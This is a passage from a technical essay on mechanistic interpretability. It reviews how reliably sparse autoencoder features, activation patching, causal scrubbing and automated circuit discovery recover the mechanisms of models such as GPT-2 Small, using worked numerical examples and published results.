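| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | code |

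Only the features for the closing parenthesis and "question" matched the prediction. David then looked for the features that most strongly influenced these two. For each, he found two with no clear meaning and one that represented casual exclamations. Both predictions shared the exclamation feature and one of the unclear features, so the graph didn't explain why the model closed a parenthesis after one prompt and wrote "question" after the other.

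Five prompts is a small sample, and expecting a single feature to name the answer is strict. The model could produce "Jordan" by combining a feature for the surnames of people named Michael with a feature for basketball. The uninformative connections are a more serious failure, because a circuit is supposed to explain how one step leads to the next. David attributes this failure to each SAE describing only one point in the model, and expects cross-layer transcoders to do better. However, cross-layer transcoders can skip the model's intermediate steps.

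### Certifying a reconstruction

Before relying on an SAE, a researcher can at least check how much of the model's behaviour its reconstructions preserve. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for this. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. They call the result a proxy for the model, and they allow it to use only features that appeared in a separate set of calibration texts. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the certificate is:

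model's loss ≤ proxy's loss + g + Δη

Here, g is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, η is the share of new texts that need a feature missing from the calibration set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B.

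| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Proxy's loss | g | Certificate with unlimited data | Proxy's top token matches the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

No amount of data would produce an informative certificate at layer 16 or at the three earlier layers tested. The reconstructions there are less accurate, and later layers amplify the errors. But the certificates for GPT-2 Small hardly varied with depth, so early layers are not always worse.

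The standard is also very low. Layer 20 passes even though the proxy's top token differs from the model's almost two thirds of the time, and we could hardly trust a circuit traced through that proxy. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal claim only that a certified SAE preserves predictive information, not that its features are meaningful or have a causal role. Their figures may understate the quality of some SAEs, because they kept only the 64 strongest features at each token, even for SAEs designed to work differently.

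### Different dictionaries for the same activations

A perfect reconstruction wouldn't settle the matter either, because different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Suppose a model represents any name with the vector (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the name is "John". The activation is then (1, 0) for "Mary" and (1, 1) for "John". Two SAEs could describe this as follows:

| Direction of the "name" feature | Direction of the "John" feature | Active on "John" | Sparsity penalty on "John" |
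|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | both, at 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | only "John", at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Researchers call this absorption, because the "John" feature has absorbed the information that the word is a name. The "name" feature is inactive on "John", so ablating it there does nothing, even if later layers use the direction (1, 0) on every name. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

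An SAE can split one concept across several features. Removing one of them may have little effect because the others remain, so each can look unimportant. In the name-completion circuit, two of the three layer-5 features that Kissane and colleagues found are both described as responding to a repeated word that first occurred just before "and". They could represent two variables in GPT-2 Small, or one that the SAE split.

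Chance also affects which dictionary an SAE learns. Training starts from random values, so if several dictionaries do about equally well, different runs can produce different ones. Researchers therefore retrain the SAE to check whether a feature recurs. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence doesn't validate a feature's meaning. In the "John" example, every run should tend to produce the dictionary with absorption, so the misleading "name" feature would recur too.

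Problems of this kind are worst among the features that contribute most to the activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total feature activation on an input. The dominant features were harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them had nearly the same direction as another feature. An interpretability score that weights all features equally hides this, because only a few of an SAE's thousands of features are dominant. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%.

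Dominance measures activation, not influence on the output, so it doesn't follow that circuits consist mainly of bad features. But sparser SAEs for GPT-2 Small tended to have greater dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design, which casts doubt on the idea that more sparsity gives cleaner units. Zhang and Wang suggest that sparsity pressure may concentrate activation in a few features instead of dividing it into finer ones.

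### Interpretability scores for an untrained model

The usual evidence that features are meaningful is an automated score. One language model describes a feature after seeing texts that strongly activate it, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. A good control is to apply the same procedure to a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues did this and found similar overall scores for random and trained transformers in several settings.

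An untrained transformer still receives a different vector for each word, so an SAE can find easily described features that respond to particular words. A high interpretability score can therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the transformer, which tests how much the scores depend on what the SAE has learned.

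Both controls show that a score has to be compared with its value under randomisation before it counts as evidence. They do not show that the features of a trained model are meaningless. Even after this comparison, a feature can be easy to describe without being a variable that the model uses.

### Comparing features with known variables

Name completion allows a more direct test because earlier research had identified some of the variables involved. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then built a dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute:

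u_v = average activation on prompts with value v − average activation on all prompts

activation ≈ overall average + u_(right name) + u_(repeated name) + u_(order)

Suppose the average activation is (1, 2) over all prompts, (4, 2) when the correct name is "Mary" and (1, 5) when it is "Alice". Subtracting the overall average gives a direction of (3, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 3) for "Alice". To replace "Mary" with "Alice" in an activation of (4.5, 1.5), we subtract the "Mary" direction and add the "Alice" direction, which gives (1.5, 4.5).

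Makelov and colleagues tested such edits in each main group of heads in the circuit. For comparison, they replaced the heads' entire activations with those from a prompt that had the new value. The two methods led the model to predict the same token more than 80% of the time, so the attributes are a reasonable benchmark. The result for the repeated name is weak evidence, though, because the prediction was mostly the same without any edit.

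They compared this supervised dictionary with SAEs trained on name-completion prompts and with general SAEs trained on web text.

| | Supervised dictionary | SAEs trained on the task | General SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reconstruction preserve the behaviour? | mostly | clearly less well | worse still |
| How many features does an edit change? | one removed, one added | up to six, with success for the order and slight success for the right name | often 32 or more for a reliable effect |
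| Do features match the attributes? | yes, by design | many do | many of those active on the task do |

The editing test allowed for SAEs that divide the information in an unexpected way. For each prompt, an algorithm chose which features to remove and add, based only on how close the edit brought the activation to the desired one. It didn't matter what the features meant or whether the same ones worked for other prompts. Even so, edits with the general SAEs often had to remove nearly everything the features contributed, which comes close to replacing the whole activation.

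Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with the feature directions fixed at random values. These were much worse for editing than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, so learning the directions helps. But they were about as good as the general SAEs, which is discouraging because most circuit research uses general SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the random-direction SAEs, since they could still learn from name-completion prompts when to activate each feature. The team also did little tuning, so better-trained general SAEs might do better.

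The results for interpretability were more positive. To decide whether a feature matched a description, the team combined two measures. Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature is active:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active on ten prompts, the right name is "Mary" on eight of them, and there are 16 "Mary" prompts in all. The feature's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. For SAEs trained on the task, keeping only features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features did much of the damage that mean ablation does. The features that matched descriptions also agreed with Wang and colleagues' account of each head. General SAEs had many such features too, but editing with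 them again required changing a large number of them.

An SAE can also miss a variable that the model uses. The query of name mover 10.0 contains both the right name and the repeated name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Whatever settings Makelov and colleagues used, the SAEs they trained on the task found features for many of the right names but few of the repeated ones. The signal for the right name is slightly larger, and when they artificially shrank it, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. They call this effect feature occlusion. A circuit drawn from these SAEs would have largely omitted the repeated name from this head's input.

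### Do selection scores predict the effect of an edit?

Researchers often look for features by checking which ones are more active when the model behaves in a certain way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether this difference in activity predicts the effect of editing a feature. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large.

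A score can be wrong if, for example, two entries of an activation are always equal on real prompts but the later layers read only the second. Raising the first entry alone then has no effect on the answer's logit, even though the logit is higher by 1 whenever that entry is. We can't learn this from the prompts, because the two entries never differ in them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations alone don't determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction the observed prompts don't cover.

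They then compared two predictions for features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. One came from a straight line fitted to the relationship between a feature's direction at the last token and the log probability of the answer, and the other from the gradient-based estimate used in attribution patching. When they removed single features, the gradient-based estimate correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the fitted line.

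The fitted line did badly partly because it covered only the last token, where many of the features were never active. It predicted no change for those features, which counted as wrong. Lines fitted to averages over all positions still overestimated the effects overall. The slope-based estimate was accurate for small edits, but when the team added five times a feature's maximum activation, it was off by more than half in most cases.

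The choice of method also affects which features a researcher would study. In 28 comparisons, the slope-based estimate identified the feature with the largest measured effect 16 times, the statistical importance score three times, and the fitted line once.

This problem applies to feature searches based on activity alone, such as Moghadasi and Ghaderi's search for features that tracked the model's failures, but not to the circuits of Marks and colleagues, who select features by their estimated effect. Guo and colleagues still consider activity scores useful for finding candidates. They also don't claim that a large effect shows a feature is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it.

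### Features as a source of hypotheses

SAEs may be most useful in circuit research for finding candidate variables, since a supervised dictionary can only contain variables that someone has already thought of. Kissane and colleagues used SAE features to identify a new candidate for name completion, the repeated name's position relative to "and", and then tested it without the SAE. If the features had been misleading, the prediction would probably have failed and the researchers would have lost some time.

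This defence covers only hypotheses that researchers go on to test without the SAE, so it doesn't cover a circuit diagram whose nodes are all SAE features and which is tested only by editing those features. It also doesn't justify concluding that a variable is absent just because no feature represents it, since absorption, occlusion and reconstruction error can all hide a variable that the model uses.

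### Are neurons already legible?

The case for SAEs has rested on the belief that neurons are too hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, disputes this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons have one main meaning, which researchers missed because their tools and descriptions were poor.

His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now says it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still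 detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata also thinks neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If we saw only the first and last, we might call the neuron polysemantic.

He gives estimates for two language models. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, he judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model, extracts in the newsletter thezvi give these preliminary figures:

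| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A pole is apparently one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative counts as two.

In a 2023 project at OpenAI, Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. The rise from that figure to the new ones doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have turned out to be, because the methods differ. The 2023 project used an automated test of how well a written description predicted each neuron's activations, while the new figures count neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron that detects V shapes could fail the first test if its description was "cats and cars", and still pass the second. The tools have also improved,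 and the 90% comes from a different model and counts poles instead of neurons.

The GPT-2 XL estimate has a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" matters much more, because someone who looks hard enough can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. A good description should also predict which similar inputs will leave the neuron inactive, as the V-shape account does for the dobermann. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata calls the language-model results preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

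Nanda also doubts that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does can be sure they have the complete picture. This matters for circuits because a neuron whose main function is unrelated to names could still affect name completion through a secondary function. A description of its main function would then be correct but would not explain its role in the circuit.

Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features, which is that the model computes their activations itself. There is therefore no reconstruction error, and the neurons don't change when a researcher trains another dictionary. The description of a neuron may still be wrong or incomplete. The same is true of an SAE feature, but the model may also not use the feature at all. Cammarata's estimates would help little with the name-completion circuit as it stands, though, because all 26 of its components are attention heads.

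## Can a wrong circuit pass the tests?

An intervention can change a model's answer exactly as a circuit hypothesis predicts even if the hypothesis is false. The clearest example is patching along a single direction in an activation, which is also how researchers edit SAE features and lens vectors.

### A patch that opens an unused route

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher copies only the amount of v from prompt A into prompt B and leaves the rest of B's activation alone:

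h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 2 if "Mary" comes before "John" in the sentence and −2 if "John" comes first, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 on every prompt. This activation doesn't affect which name the model outputs, because the information about the order of the names travels by another route.

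Patching from a "Mary"-first prompt into a "John"-first prompt along v = (0.71, 0.71) replaces the "John"-first activation's component along v, −1.41, with the "Mary"-first activation's, 1.41. The patch therefore adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or (2, 2).

| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Entry that the later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| First entry | (2, 0) | 0 |
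| Second entry | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Amount along v | (0, 2) | 2 |

Only the mixed direction changes the output. Its first part picks up the difference between the prompts, and its second part turns that difference into a change in the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first part causally disconnected and the second dormant. It calls the result an interpretability illusion, because a researcher who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the activation to determine which name came first.

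MLP layers have a lot of room for such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so the neurons' activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal about name order that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), in which gradient descent finds the direction along which patching best changes the answer. They applied it to the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference. A drop of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

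| What the patch copies | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that can be read downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, the readable part is the component that the output matrix does not map to zero, and in the residual stream it is the component that can affect the name movers' queries.

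Replacing the MLP activation only along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but replacing the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, and it closely resembles the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction, as expected from Wang and colleagues' circuit.

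Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, since the team tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. They found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect a direction like this to exist in most MLP layers that sit between two communicating components.

The same effect may explain why earlier researchers could change a model's answer about, say, the Eiffel Tower by editing an MLP layer that didn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along one direction, and that removing the disconnected part of that direction removes almost all of their effect. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route, so its success is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

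### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept most of the measurements but reject the term "interpretability illusion". They begin with Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x.

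Patching the third value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two values also gives 5, because the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. Makelov and colleagues regard the third value as the real route and the mixture as the illusion. But Wu and colleagues point out that the third value fails the test used on the MLP. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output shrinks the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives only 1.8.

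This calculation is less damaging than it looks. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is much shorter than 1, which weakens the patch. Rescaling it to length 1 returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that this would make the shortfall worse. The mixture also gives 5 after rescaling. Because this network has only one output, the output depends on only one direction, and every candidate reduces to it. The test therefore can't separate real routes from false ones in the toy network, but it could still be useful in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

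Wu and colleagues also make a stronger, more general argument. Ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that don't affect later layers, so a direction that faithfully describes a variable may well have a component with no effect on those layers. They see the MLP direction as a fact about the geometry of the model's activations, and they don't consider it an error for a method to find it.

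They also question how much effect the patches had. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and a large percentage drop in logit difference can be trivial if the model was already almost undecided. This drop was not trivial, because removing 47% of an average logit difference of 3.5 lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Their objection to the experiments on facts is more serious. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that simply forces one fixed answer would pass.

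Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment and got nearly the same results, with 70% of answers changing for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They then tried the attention heads of layer 8. No single head changed any answers, and the two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together changed fewer than 20%. They concluded that the signal is spread across the layer's heads. But a count of changed answers leaves out any effect on the logits that is too small to reverse the preference, so two heads could still have much larger effects than the others.

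The remaining disagreement is about which units we should treat as separate in an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values could make the mixture the real route. In GPT-2 Small, a similar rotation would have to combine the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They also accept that the patch might be separating two real signals that cancel in the MLP. They consider this unlikely, because the same would have to be true of MLP layers throughout the model, and even of one with random weights. The random-weight result makes their view more convincing for this layer, but someone who doesn't accept layers and heads as natural boundaries could still reject it, and no measurement in either paper would settle that disagreement.

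There is less controversy about the practical advice, which is to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to prefer the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it at the patched token.

### Making every swap the hypothesis allows

A researcher can list every swap that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true and make them all at once, rather than look for one intervention that works. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, gives an algorithm for this. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the hypothesis is that a component only detects whether a number is even. If that is true, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should make no difference.

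A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping between them. In Redwood Research's example, the model receives three numbers. Component A supposedly checks whether the first is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either A or B is true. The third number and component C shouldn't matter. The test then runs as follows:

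1. Choose a random input, such as (5, 6, 7). The proposed algorithm makes D true.
2. Work backwards from the output. For D, choose another input on which D is true, such as (8, 0, 4). On that input, A is true and B is false.
3. For A, choose an input on which A is true, such as (5, 1, 2). For B, choose one on which B is false, such as (2, 3, 9). For C, choose any input.
4. Do the same one step further back. A keeps the 5, but its second and third numbers come from a random input.
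5. Compute the output from this patchwork and measure the loss against the correct answer for the first input. Repeat many times and take the average.

If the hypothesis is right, A is still true, B is still false and D is still true. If A in fact checks whether the first number is greater than 6, the 5 makes it false, D becomes false and the loss rises. The score compares three average losses:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

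L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are paired with the answers to other inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged.

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to the main hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third head checks that no closing bracket comes too early. This hypothesis recovered 88–93% of the loss. More detailed claims about how the model represents the information scored lower, in some cases lower than the researchers had expected given their confidence in the explanation.

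They also studied induction heads in a two-layer model, starting with broad claims about which connections matter and refining them step by step. The heads' attention turned out to depend on several sources of information, so the usual description of an induction head is incomplete.

### How a false hypothesis can still score well

Recovering 88% of the loss doesn't mean that a hypothesis explains 88% of the mechanism. One of the detailed bracket hypotheses recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22, more than twice the 0.573 that a model would get by always giving the same probability. If the original model's loss was close to zero, L_random was about 4.4, and the constant guess would score about 87%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hypothesis, because resampling passes on the model's own confident outputs, so each mistake adds a lot to the scrubbed model's loss.

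Vague hypotheses also have an advantage, because they can hardly fail. Each distinction in a hypothesis rules out some swaps, and a hypothesis that treats the whole bracket classifier as a single step allows only swaps between strings with the same answer. Passing the test then explains nothing about how the classifier works. The forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that the method can't distinguish hypotheses that give the same output for every input. A commenter replied that it can if the hypothesis describes the intermediate steps. A hypothesis that spelled out the steps of quicksort would fail on a model that sorted with merge sort.

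Causal scrubbing might not catch the patching illusion either. Suppose a hypothesis includes the real route for name order but also claims, falsely, that the mixed direction from the two-entry example carries name order. The test would copy the component along that direction from a prompt with the same name order and take the rest of the activation from a random prompt. If the original prompt has "Mary" first and the random prompt has "John" first, the result is again (0, 2), which pushes the model towards the right answer. The false claim would pass the test and could even raise the score above 100%.

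An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If component C introduces errors on some inputs, resampling it moves those errors to other inputs and leaves the average loss about the same. A researcher might conclude that C is irrelevant when it determines which answers are wrong. Comparing the losses input by input would show C's effect.

A harder problem to fix is that causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite the model's computation in any form that gives the same outputs on the data. They need this freedom to test claims about a direction, for example, because they have to split the activation into that direction and a remainder. But a rewrite can introduce steps that the model doesn't take, and at the extreme it could replace the model with a table of its answers. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues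 call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend something like adversarial validation, in which a critic looks for flaws that the hypothesis's author missed. The computation required is another obstacle. The number of paths through a model grows exponentially as they branch, and each path needs a separate partial run, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) considers the method impractical for even moderately complicated hypotheses.

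Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when the proposed variable does, whereas an interchange intervention usually checks that the output changes correctly when the variable changes. On the input (5, 0, 7), for instance, replacing A's activation with its value on (1, 0, 7) should turn the answer from true to false. The share of such predictions that are correct is the interchange intervention accuracy. These tests belong to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) places causal scrubbing in the same framework and notes that it intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. Although causal scrubbing makes more interventions, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three standards. Full causal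 abstraction is the most demanding, and a method that checks consistency one step at a time falls in between. Even full causal abstraction applies only to the algorithms and mappings a researcher thinks of trying. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a researcher who tests the wrong ones can miss a structure that is there.

### Putting published circuits to a statistical test

None of these scores has a natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) try to supply one with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They resemble the faithfulness, completeness and minimality criteria for the name-completion circuit, but statistical tests can also account for chance variation in the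 results.

The researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. The synthetic circuits, built into a model by hand, matched the ideal properties, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. We would hope for this result if the tests work, though a hand-built circuit may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of its model. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider literature, where a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

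### One network, two correct algorithms

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits might pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough for researchers to list all the candidate explanations of how they compute simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

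A two-neuron network shows how this can happen. It receives a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

In the first account, h₁ counts the ones, h₂ detects whether both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts 2 from the count if they are. In the second, the network computes "at least one" as h₁ − h₂ and "both" as h₂, and the output is "at least one" minus "both".

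| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Count (first account) | At least one (second account) | Both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both accounts also correctly predict the effects of interventions. Suppose we run the network on inputs 0 and 0, but set "both" to its value on inputs 1 and 1. Under the first account, the count stays at 0, so we change only h₂, and the output becomes −2. Under the second, "at least one" stays at 0, so we raise h₁ and h₂ together, and the output becomes −1. Each result matches the formula of the account being tested. Both accounts pass their own tests because they differ on what it means to change one variable and leave the others alone.

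We might prefer the first account because each of its variables is a single neuron, but this preference about units doesn't come from the interventions. Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues over a similar preference.

### Different settings, different circuits

Researchers can't list every candidate circuit in larger models, but they can run an automatic search more than once and compare the circuits it finds. They usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

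*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) did this for a search method called EAP-IG, which scores each connection with the gradient-based estimate used in attribution patching. The researchers changed how the method combines scores across prompts and what it substitutes for an activation. In one Llama model, on the task of completing a range with a later year, the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.086, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 16. On name completion, two variants of the method had an overlap of 0.071.

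Earlier work found that EAP-IG gives significantly different circuits for different samples of the same kind of prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) repeatedly drew 1,000 examples from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. A modified method, CEAP, found circuits that varied less between samples and were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. Some of the earlier variation must therefore have come from the search method rather than the model.

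But the same paper reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and the researchers ran a separate search for each template. Two searches can therefore find different circuits and both be right, because they used different prompts. Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit by averaging over 15 templates. If GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for some of those templates, the 26 heads could be a combination of several circuits, and no single prompt would need them all.

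*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight choices, including the ablation method, the measure of behaviour, the size of the circuit and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, so a careful researcher could have chosen any of them. The resulting circuits had an average instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they were more alike than expected by chance. However, their behaviour agreed little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results cover one model and one task, so they don't show how common the problem is.

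### Can several accounts be right?

One reply is that we shouldn't expect a single correct explanation, because the same process can be described accurately at different levels of detail. Wu and colleagues take a similar view of the toy network, which they say copies its input in two different ways. They connect this to the fact that linear algebra has no preferred set of axes.

The reply works when one account is a coarser version of the other. "The network checks whether exactly one input is 1" is compatible with both accounts of the two-neuron network, just as "GPT-2 Small avoids the repeated name" is compatible with any account of how it does so. The reply works less well for competing accounts at the same level of detail. If two attention-head circuits share 13 connections out of 100, neither is a coarser version of the other. Either they describe different parts of the mechanism, or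 they apply to different prompts, or at least one contains connections that don't matter.

Experiments can often distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could ablate the connections found only in the first circuit, then those found only in the second, then both sets. If the behaviour survives each separate ablation but not the combined one, the circuits probably contain two routes that back each other up. If it survives all three, the disputed connections are probably unnecessary, at least on those prompts. Repeating the test on each template separately would show whether the model uses the two circuits for different kinds of sentence.

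When rival explanations name the same components but differ on what they compute, the researcher needs a prompt on which they make different predictions. Replacing "and" with "alongside" tested two explanations of the position signal in the name-completion circuit, because only one of them gave "and" a role. Intervening on an intermediate step can also separate two explanations if only one includes that step. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a targeted edit with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence of a mechanism, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before calling the evidence strong. No test inside the two-neuron network would be enough to decide between the two accounts of it. If the network were part of a larger model, we could see whether another component reads the count or "at least one", which would give us a reason to prefer one set of variables.

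## Do the methods find the right circuit when it is known in advance?

We can't check a proposed circuit for GPT-2 Small against the true mechanism, because all we know about that mechanism comes from the methods we want to test. Researchers therefore test the methods on cases where they can know the answer. Some build a circuit into a model, some generate activations from features they chose, and some train models whose circuits are small enough to read in full.

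### Building the circuit in

Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer that runs it, so we can be certain of the circuit. But the model is unlike anything that ordinary training produces, because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*).

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to follow the compiled circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component and then combine three penalties:

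1. Run the new model normally and penalise wrong answers.
2. In both models, replace one step's activation with its value on a second input, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
3. In the new model, do the same to a component with no assigned step, and penalise any change in the answer.

An earlier version of this training left out the last penalty. Suppose component A is meant to compute the program's output, 3x. If component B adds x and component C subtracts it, the model still gives the right answers and responds correctly to changes in A. But replacing B's activation alone changes the output, so B and C are part of the mechanism even though the intended circuit omits them. In the team's tests, models trained without the last penalty did have components like this.

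The collection contains 86 models, one of which has a simplified name-completion circuit built in. One step finds the position of the repeated name, another passes that position on, and a name mover raises the logits of all the other names. The circuit has no backup or negative name movers.

The team scores a search method by how well it ranks true connections above false ones, using a measure called AUROC. Suppose a method gives two true connections scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true connection scores higher in five of the six pairs of a true and a false connection, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

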